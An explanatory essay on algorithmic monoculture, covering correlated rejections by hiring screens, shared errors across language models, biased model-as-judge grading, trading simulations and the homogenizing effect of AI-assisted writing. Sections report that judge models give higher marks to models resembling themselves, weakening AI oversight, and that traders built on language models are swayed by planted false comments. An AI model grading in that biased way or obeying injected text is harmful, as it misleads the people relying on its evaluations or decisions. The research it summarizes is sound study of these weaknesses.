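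Many of the models fail when each position is tested separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 were below the threshold, and these received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions were below the threshold, and these received 15% of all applications from Asian applicants. If the models for these positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most-selected group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the real numbers are probably higher.

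Averages can conceal this because disparities in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. In an invented example, 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each job. The tool recommends 70% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white applicants for the warehouse job, but 40% and 58% for the finance job. The finance job has an impact ratio of 0.69, which fails. Across both jobs, the rates are 55% and 59%, and the ratio is 0.93, which passes.

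Some single models were unfair by the regulators' own standard, but testing each one properly would have revealed this, so it isn't a failure of composition. Excess joint rejection, like the shared errors of the ten advisers, can occur even when every model passes. For example, two models that each reject 40% of every racial group have impact ratios of exactly 1, whether or not they reject the same people.

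New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was an early attempt to regulate hiring algorithms directly. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which a vendor supplies data from several employers and the auditor pools it. The tool in the example selected 44% of Black applicants and 52% of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.84. That pooled figure could hide a much lower ratio for a particular employer or position.

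The city's official guidance, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that employers in a pooled audit need not have used the tool for the same type of position. It adds that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

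Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to test each position separately. That would reveal the racial disparities but not the joint rejections, because auditors calculate an impact ratio from each group's totals alone. To count joint rejections, an auditor has to track the same person across employers. A single employer can't do this, but a vendor often can, since it may have records of the same applicant at many clients. The researchers therefore suggest that government agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' data.

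### Is joint rejection unjust?

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. (Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 model.) Their main point is that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Rejection by one firm also doesn't imply rejection by all, even when every firm uses the same ranking, because once the first firm has hired its top-ranked candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the list for the next.

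The pymetrics study instead measures who passes a screen with a fixed pass mark. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote it, has argued elsewhere that people rejected by every screen have a legitimate complaint if firms could easily avoid this, for example by each randomizing some of its decisions. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen does little for someone who doesn't get the job, apart from some encouragement and perhaps interview practice. If they are right, having fewer people rejected by every screen would mostly change who is unemployed rather than how many people are.

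Monoculture might still leave the same people unemployed year after year, but so can separate algorithms. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. Firm 1 ranks them A, B, C and firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, so they hire A and C. The next year both rankings reverse, and the firms hire C and A. B is left out both times despite never ranking last. If the firms shared a ranking, they would hire the top two candidates, so anyone who moved up from last place would be hired.

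Their argument is strongest in a market where everyone applies everywhere and every job gets filled. Real applicants apply to a limited number of jobs, and employers who all pursue the same favourites may fail to fill their vacancies. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge these complications and call for empirical work. They take other objections to a shared algorithm more seriously than exclusion. Separate evaluators collectively have more information, and they are more likely to try out people whom a single algorithm would keep overlooking. In their simulations, ordinary monoculture led to worse hires than separate evaluations did. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate evaluations led to the best hires, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build one cheaply, since somebody would still have to produce those evaluations.

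Even if the number of jobs is fixed, it matters who gets them. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something that can't be divided should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with somewhat weaker claims should still have some chance. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that people with weaker claims should get a chance, and think fairness may just require giving jobs to the people with the strongest claims. If so, it is not unjust for every employer to reject the same person when the rejections reflect a real difference in suitability. For example, ten delivery companies that all turn down an applicant without a driving licence do that person no wrong, even though their decisions are perfectly correlated.

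This defence works only if the rejections are accurate, and nobody outside pymetrics knows whether they are. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job. The models were trained to find people who resemble current employees, which is not quite the same as finding people who would perform well. The 10% of applicants who received four rejections may have been unsuited to all four jobs, or their one session of games may have misrepresented them.

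Employers could find out by letting a random sample of rejected applicants through the screen and seeing how they perform, as Bana recommends in Smith's interview. If many of them do well, more accurate models would help only up to a point, because every model would still depend on the same record of how each applicant played the games. Letting people replay the games before each application would give them a fresh chance without changing the models.

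## Language models that make the same mistakes

The pymetrics models all judged an applicant by the same record of games. Employers could try to avoid this link between models by screening résumés with language models from different companies, and many people use a second chatbot to check the first. Both approaches work only if the models make different mistakes.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

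In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and the other, HELM, run by Stanford (71 models, 14,042 questions). They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

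For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. HELM's questions have three wrong options each, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random picks. One Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

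Random picks are a weak baseline, however, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who independently get the capital of Australia wrong will probably both say Sydney. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, which covers 38 models, including the recent GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers are to models in general. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared wrong answers averaged about 0.14. Kim and colleagues' 60% isn't directly comparable because it uses a different measure, but tempting options probably explain a good part of it.

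The answer key can also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory study, mentions a question where the key lists option B but all four models tested chose D. More generally, Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of excess agreement a study finds depends on its baseline and on which models and questions it includes.

### How many independent opinions a panel is worth

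Developers often have a panel of models vote on which of two answers is better, and treat agreement as evidence. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent opinions that such a panel is worth. Let ρ be the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err on the same items. If each model's error has variance σ², the average error of *n* models has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent errors has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

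*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Five models with ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent opinions. Adding more models hardly helps, because the number of independent opinions, *m*, can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here.

This ρ measures how strongly two models tend to err on the same questions, while Kim and colleagues' 60% is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Suppose two models each err on 20% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions and ρ is 0, even if they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. If both are wrong on 13.6% of questions, ρ is 0.6, even if they never choose the same wrong option.

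Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the formula to 21 judge configurations that checked product data for online shops. In the newest measurement, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses. They compared a panel of five small open models, each given two prompts, to a panel of three leading models from different companies.

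| Panel | Judges | Average ρ | Independent opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven companies | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

When models share errors, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The difficulty of the items explains little of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06.

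The formula doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be, though. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time on the main dataset, barely better than its best member at 71.8%, and on two other datasets it did worse than its best member. The panel in *SynthAVE* beat all its members, although it was equivalent to only slightly more independent opinions than Kohli's.

Human panels seem to do better. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent opinions on these tasks. But Kohli drew the labels at random from the same 100 people whose majority defined the correct answer, which favours the humans.

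### Why better models may err more alike

Two language models agree on wrong answers more often when they come from the same company, share an architecture or are both more accurate than average. In the Hugging Face data, a shared company raised agreement on wrong answers by 7 percentage points and a shared architecture by 8, with other characteristics held constant. On HELM, a shared company added only 2 points, and accuracy made a larger difference. Two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 13.5 points more often than two average models did, compared with 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

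In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They studied 130 models, comparing each with similarly accurate models from other developers. Their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected by chance given two models' accuracy, and it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

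Both studies use models from 2024 or earlier, but results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that the pattern persists. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated with one another (0.42 on average) as three Gemini models were (0.40). Nobody knows why, though overlapping training data and similar training methods are obvious candidates. Hossain and colleagues tested one method by training three small models with reinforcement learning, and the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly.

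Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of the trend. Suppose several judges each err independently on 5% of items, and the key is wrong for 3%. The judges then appear to err on 7.7% of items, and their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.33, because usually all of them are marked wrong where the key is wrong. If the judges err on 35% of items instead, the same key produces a correlation of only 0.01. Better models would therefore look more alike even if their real mistakes were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation, but they report this for the small models, where little change is expected. Rechecking the items that all the leading models got wrong would help show how much of the trend comes from the key.

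### Models that grade other models

Developers increasingly use one model to grade another's answers, and errors the two models share bias the grades. Kim and colleagues used the judge's own answers as the answer key in their test. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and the graded model on 60, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong option on 5 of those 15, the judge gives the model 55 + 5 = 60 marks, which happens to match its true score. If they choose the same wrong option on 9, the judge gives it 55 + 9 = 64, which is 4 too many.

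Kim and colleagues found that judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't reward a correct answer that differs from its own.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. The judges generally gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A judge from another company is therefore not necessarily neutral.

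### Simulated hiring with language models

Kim and colleagues also used their résumé ratings to simulate hiring. In the first simulation, up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). If all the firms used the same language model, they would interview the same people and leave out 75%. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got no interview. Some of that 20% were probably unsuited to the job, so not all of them were left out by mistake.

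The second simulation had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. With the number of jobs fixed, as in Hedden and Raghavan's argument about exclusion, a shared model had advantages for applicants. Those who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better, because the top-ranked applicants received many offers and could choose. Applying widely also mattered less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked at random, but only twice as likely when they all used the same model.

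Of the language-model arrangements, firms did worst when they all shared one randomly chosen model. They did best when they used the latest models from five companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) gives evidence against the strongest version of the worry about exclusion. It also tests the opposite worry, that equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's fate depends on which one an institution uses. The study ran 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. According to its code page, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, it compared models whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best. The models' predictions were similar, but people were rarely left with no recourse at any of them. Even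 changing the prompt for a single model produced some variety.

This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' results. Fifty models can agree closely in pairs and still seldom all reject the same person, since one acceptance is enough to give that person a chance. Unanimous rejection is also much more likely when every firm turns away three-quarters of applicants, as in their first simulation.

### When traders act alike

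Similar behaviour among traders can be useful or harmful, depending on whether the traders are right. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They split each model's trades into a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the average remainder across *N* traders has variance (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ². Adding traders shrinks only the first term. They estimate that even an unlimited number of traders would remove only about half the variance.

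The remainders were more correlated between more capable models, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This is weak evidence, since seven models make only 21 pairs and several of the models were small. The scenarios also varied in recent price trends and analysts' views, so some of the similarity may reflect sensible reactions to the same information.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one language model. As the number of copies grew, the price followed the true value more closely. Agreement among the models lowered risk here because they had sound information.

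In another version, every model received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. Here the price moved further from the asset's value as more language models joined, until the average error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models tested, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, whereas all three models always did so when the comments were harmless.

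Each market used copies of a single model, and every copy read the same false comments, so the experiment doesn't show that a mixture of models would have been safer. A developer could have found the weakness by showing one model those comments, and a model that resisted them would have prevented most of the damage. But testing one trader would not show how far the price moves when all the traders make the same mistake.

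### Did shared errors pass into human forecasts?

People who consult different models before making a judgement may all absorb the same error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this on Metaculus, a forecasting website. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now older models, each gave a probability for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, so by the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent opinions.

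That figure probably overstates how much bias they share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors under this definition, because they both miss each outcome by the same amount in the same direction.

To test whether the errors had spread, Spiro used 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each one, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after the end of January 2023. The crowd had moved slightly toward the models' forecasts, but also toward the eventual outcomes. Once he controlled for the outcomes, he found no statistically significant influence from the models.

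The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size estimated, so it could not rule out an influence. It covered just the first few months after the launch, before the three models existed. The forecasters in the test were also more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. Whether less expert people adopt shared AI errors today is still unknown.

Spiro also compared average errors across five subject areas. Before ChatGPT, the crowd's errors followed a pattern similar to the models' (a correlation of 0.87), but the similarity disappeared afterwards. With only five areas, this change could easily be chance. If the early similarity is real, the models probably learned biases that people already had, so asking a model for a second opinion could confirm a person's mistake.

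### Better models or more varied ones

Accuracy can matter more than variety. On one of Hossain and colleagues' datasets, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time. A vote of five small models was right only 70.5% of the time, although the five were equivalent to twice as many independent opinions as the three. If the leading models had been equally accurate but made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors removed most of the benefit of voting.

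Adding the five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of independent opinions, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, less often than the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best, scoring 71.3% against 68.0% for the three leading models. Variety may therefore be most useful where no model is very accurate.

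Knowing which companies made a set of models is a poor guide to how much the models differ. Tieman and Markou instead used a file-compression program to compare patterns in models' ordinary writing. Failures were about half as correlated in the pairs whose writing differed most as in the most similar pairs (0.09 against 0.17). They have not yet tested whether choosing models this way improves a panel. Developers could also train models to make different mistakes. But, as Ross and colleagues point out, each user has an incentive to pick the most capable model available, which may leave too little variety, as with Kleinberg and Raghavan's two firms.

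## Chatbot answers and AI-assisted writing that grow alike

Chatbots get many requests that have no single correct answer, such as requests for a story idea, a wedding toast or an overview of the Cold War. A model can serve each user well and still narrow the range of what users as a group read and write, because it gives many of them similar answers.

### Many good answers, few different ones

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, picking a word and repeating. It learned these probabilities from text that people wrote. If it expressed each idea exactly as often as people do, a thousand users would get about as much variety as a thousand human writers would produce. Variety shrinks when the model favours common ideas more strongly than people do.

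Software settings can make chatbots' answers more alike. Developers often set a chatbot to ignore unlikely words. With a setting called top-p at 0.9, for example, it chooses each word only from the most likely options, whose probabilities add up to 90%, so it never starts to express some rare ideas.

Training on people's ratings can narrow the answers further. If 60% of raters prefer a sentimental toast and 40% a funny one, a model trained to earn the highest average rating will learn to write sentimental toasts for everyone. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue that current training methods tend to be built on a single notion of quality. They collected 25 people's judgements of each answer and found that models used as judges matched human ratings less well where people's tastes differed.

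Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. They compared answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The average distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after the models had learned to imitate example answers, and 0.172 after preference training. (Identical answers would have a distance of 0.)

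The effect on a population also depends on how many people use the model. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) gives a simple formula. Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that a person without AI picks idea *j*, *q*ⱼ the probability that a person with AI does, and *x* the share of people who use AI. The chance that two random people end up with the same idea is

(1 − *x*)² Σ*p*ⱼ² + 2*x*(1 − *x*) Σ*p*ⱼ*q*ⱼ + *x*² Σ*q*ⱼ².

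Suppose writers are choosing among ten equally good ideas for a story. On their own, they pick each idea 10% of the time, while a model suggests one of them 55% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Two writers choose the same idea 10% of the time if nobody uses the model, 10.2% if a tenth of writers use it, 15.6% if half do, and 32.5% if everyone does. No single writer could notice the change from the quality of the suggestion, because all ten ideas are equally good. A study of early users would also find little change in the population as a whole.

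### Counting the claims in chatbot answers

For factual topics, researchers can count how many different claims models' answers contain. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the University of Copenhagen, did this for 27 models. The researchers asked about 155 topics, such as democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, in 200 different ways each, and collected 1.7 million answers.

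They then had a language model split the answers into about 70 million separate claims. Other software grouped claims that imply each other, so that "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would count as one. If a fraction *p*ᵢ of the claims about a topic falls into group *i*, the diversity score is

*D* = exp(−Σ*p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ).

Ecologists use this formula, called Hill-Shannon diversity, to measure the variety of species in a habitat. Four equally common claims give a score of 4. If one of the four makes up 70% of the total and the others 10% each, the score is only 2.6, because most answers repeat the same claim. Larger samples turn up more of the rare claims, so the researchers first cut the models' samples to the same estimated level of completeness.

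Every model scored lower than a simple web search, measured from up to 40 of the top Google results on each topic. The search pages averaged 3,110, and GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, about 16% less. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of search pages was less complete than the models' samples. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly gives GPT-5's shortfall as 18.7%, which is how much more varied search was than GPT-5.

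In every model family except Qwen, newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 showed the largest gains over the previous generation. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so the gap may have changed since. Giving a model search results also made its claims more varied, raising the average score by 657 points from a base of 940. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize more of their training text and so repeat the same standard account of a topic.

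The average hides differences in whose knowledge the models pass on. For topics tied to a particular country, Wright and colleagues compared the models' English-language claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and didn't reflect the local-language articles more for any of them.

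The score counts claims without checking whether they are true or important, so a web page full of errors would raise it. The comparison is informative about a whole population, whose members ask in different ways or click on different pages and could tell one another different things. No individual reads 40 pages or 200 chatbot answers on one topic, and a person who reads a single thorough answer may well learn more than someone who clicks on the first search result.

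### Whether a second chatbot adds variety

Competition between companies could restore some variety if their models had different habits. In the example of the ten story ideas, if half of the writers switch to a second model that differs only in its favourite, the chance that two writers match falls from 32.5% to 20%.

Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give similar answers. They took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, had each of 25 models answer every request 50 times, and compared the answers' embeddings. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, so the answers have roughly the same meaning. For a single model, the average similarity between answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of phone cases,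 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and the American model GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Those figures are hard to interpret without a good baseline. Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more similar than that because they share a topic and vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and the other to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested. A revised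 version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

Jiang and colleagues also did not measure how varied people's answers would be. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. That range seems very narrow, though a group of human writers might also mention a river often, since people have compared time to one since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most of the people they recruited had used a language model.

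In studies that include human work for comparison, the models' work is usually less varied. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared six models with human authors. Measured by text embeddings, the models' mathematics problems were 41% to 112% more alike than the human ones, and their feedback on essays was 27% to 50% more alike. The models mostly gave the kinds of feedback that were most common among people, and they seldom asked students to evaluate their own writing or to connect ideas across an essay.

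### Are models becoming more alike?

Models from different companies have become more alike, but how much depends on the task. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a task that asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, the average embedding distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 for the earliest releases to below 0.40 for the latest. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

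Qiu and colleagues used 25 measures instead of one, on 15 open models from five families released between 2024 and 2026. They too found that the embedding distance between models fell, by 10%. But when they compared answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%. Models also came to differ more in vocabulary and in how they open and close an answer, while their use of lists became more alike.

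The sentence-by-sentence measure probably captures content better. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, and those ratings correlated at 0.61 with the sentence measure, compared with 0.42 for embeddings of whole answers. The claim that models are converging therefore rests largely on a measure that captures an answer's general topic better than its details.

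Individual models, however, became more repetitive by most of the 25 measures. Wright and colleagues found newer models more varied, but they asked about each topic in 200 ways and counted facts, while Qiu and colleagues repeated identical requests. Both findings can be true, because a new model may give more facts in response to different questions and still write nearly the same birthday poem whenever someone asks for one.

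### What happens when people write with AI

People can edit or reject what a model suggests, so similar suggestions need not lead to similar writing. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories. They were randomly assigned to write alone, with the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help.

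Access to up to five AI ideas raised the stories' novelty ratings by 8.1% and their usefulness ratings by 9.0%. Usefulness covered such things as whether a publisher might develop the story into a book. Writers who scored lowest on a separate word test of inventiveness gained the most, while those who scored highest gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small, but each is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range in scores among people who wrote alone. Writers with five ideas to choose from produced better stories than those with one, and their stories were not noticeably more alike.

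Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the AI, whatever the others do, but readers then have a narrower range of stories. A publisher who judged the stories one at a time would prefer the AI-assisted ones and would not notice the narrowing.

Later experiments have mostly had similar results. de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a loss of 0.334 standard deviations. If scores for how similar each piece is to its peers follow a bell curve, a random AI-assisted piece would score higher than a random unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The effect was stronger when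 the task restricted what people could write about. It also appeared in real-world settings, and there are signs that it lasts after people stop using the AI.

How people use AI affects how much variety is lost. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that as AI adoption increased, average quality generally rose and variety fell. Variety fell most steeply when the AI did all the work and its output was copied. When the human also contributed, more variety remained, though still less than in work done without AI.

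The shared style may also be closer to some people's own writing than to others'. *Technohybridism* (2026) reports that Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles, so those participants lost some of their own style along with the variety.

### Scientists who publish more on fewer topics

A similar conflict between individual and collective benefit may exist in science. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. A language model trained to recognize papers that used AI methods found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Among scientists who began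 as junior researchers, those who used AI led their first project 1.37 years earlier than those who didn't.

However, the papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space of topics and found that the region covered by a batch of AI papers was 4.63% narrower than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited one another 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many groups were working on a popular problem without building on one another's results. AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which probably explains much of the narrowing.

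The data run from 1980 to 2025, and most of the AI they cover was not chatbots. Common methods included image-recognition networks and older statistical techniques. A model that predicts protein shapes narrows research by making some questions much easier to answer than others, not by suggesting the same idea to everyone. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the few years of data since ChatGPT's release, but they call this finding preliminary.

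They also can't establish that AI caused the differences. Ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools, although the advantage remained when the researchers compared people with similar early careers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so a narrow range among them doesn't mean science as a whole has narrowed. If AI takes over routine work on data-rich problems, it could even free scientists to explore elsewhere. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls the net effect on scientific creativity theoretically ambiguous.

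### Shared and personalized assistants

A mathematical model helps to explain when writers who use AI keep their differences. In Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, each author has a preferred style, *r*ᵢ, which records how often the author likes to use each of a set of words and constructions. The assistant has a style of its own, *q*. Authors repeatedly adjust their writing toward a mixture of the two, and in the long run author *i* writes in the style

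(1 − λ)*r*ᵢ + λ*q*,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull toward the assistant. If λ is the same for everyone, the *q* terms cancel when one author's style is subtracted from another's. Any difference between two authors therefore shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size. It disappears completely only if λ is 1.

A shared assistant that learns from its users' writing changes where authors end up but does not keep them further apart. A personalized assistant does keep them further apart. If a share ρ of what it learns comes from its own user and the rest from everyone, the difference between two authors is multiplied by (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ), which is closer to 1 than the shared assistant's factor of 1 − λ. The same feedback can cause other losses when companies train new models on machine-written text.

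As an example, take two authors who each have to choose between "however" and "but". Ana prefers "however" 80% of the time and Ben 20%. The assistant starts out using it 90% of the time, and λ is 0.6. Their long-run use of "however" would be as follows:

| Assistant | Ana | Ben | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Shared, never updated | 86% | 62% | 24 points |
| Shared, learns from both equally | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
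| Personalized, learns half from its own user (ρ = 0.5) | 67% | 33% | 34 points |
| Personalized, learns only from its own user (ρ = 1) | 80% | 20% | 60 points |

Thejaswi and colleagues then let each author choose λ. An author gains from being close to the familiar style (weight *b*), which readers may find clearer, and from standing out from other authors (weight θ), but loses from departing from their own style (weight *c*). Each weight multiplies a squared distance. If the weights are the same for all authors and *b* exceeds 2θ, each author chooses λ = (*b* − θ)/(*b* − θ + *c*), but the best choice for the group is (*b* − 2θ)/(*b* − 2θ + *c*). With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and θ = 1, authors choose 0.67, but 0.5 would be best for the group.

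The gap is an externality. When Ana adopts the assistant's style, Ben stands out less from her, and she has no reason to take his loss into account. Kleinberg and Raghavan's two firms are in a similar position, since each gains by adopting the shared algorithm but both can end up worse off. If θ is 0, the two formulas agree, and the writers' convergence is simply useful standardization.

The model assumes, among other simplifications, that authors depart from the assistant's style in unrelated directions. Thejaswi and colleagues tested it only in simulations, so nobody knows realistic values for λ or θ. The model also covers only style, and a personalized assistant could preserve every author's phrasing while suggesting the same plot to all of them.

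### Code that looks alike but works differently

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that style and ideas can change separately. He analysed 61,565 programs submitted to 285 machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Such programs often contain a random seed, an arbitrary number that makes their random steps repeatable. The number 42 was already a popular choice because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about 42% of programs with a seed used 42, and by May 2026, 91.9% did.

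Burtch then compared entries within the same competition, using both the literal text of the code and embeddings designed to capture what the code does. After ChatGPT's release, the text became steadily more alike, but he found no significant change in the contestants' approaches. Variable names and the code for loading and plotting data converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge. The results were the same for people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain them.

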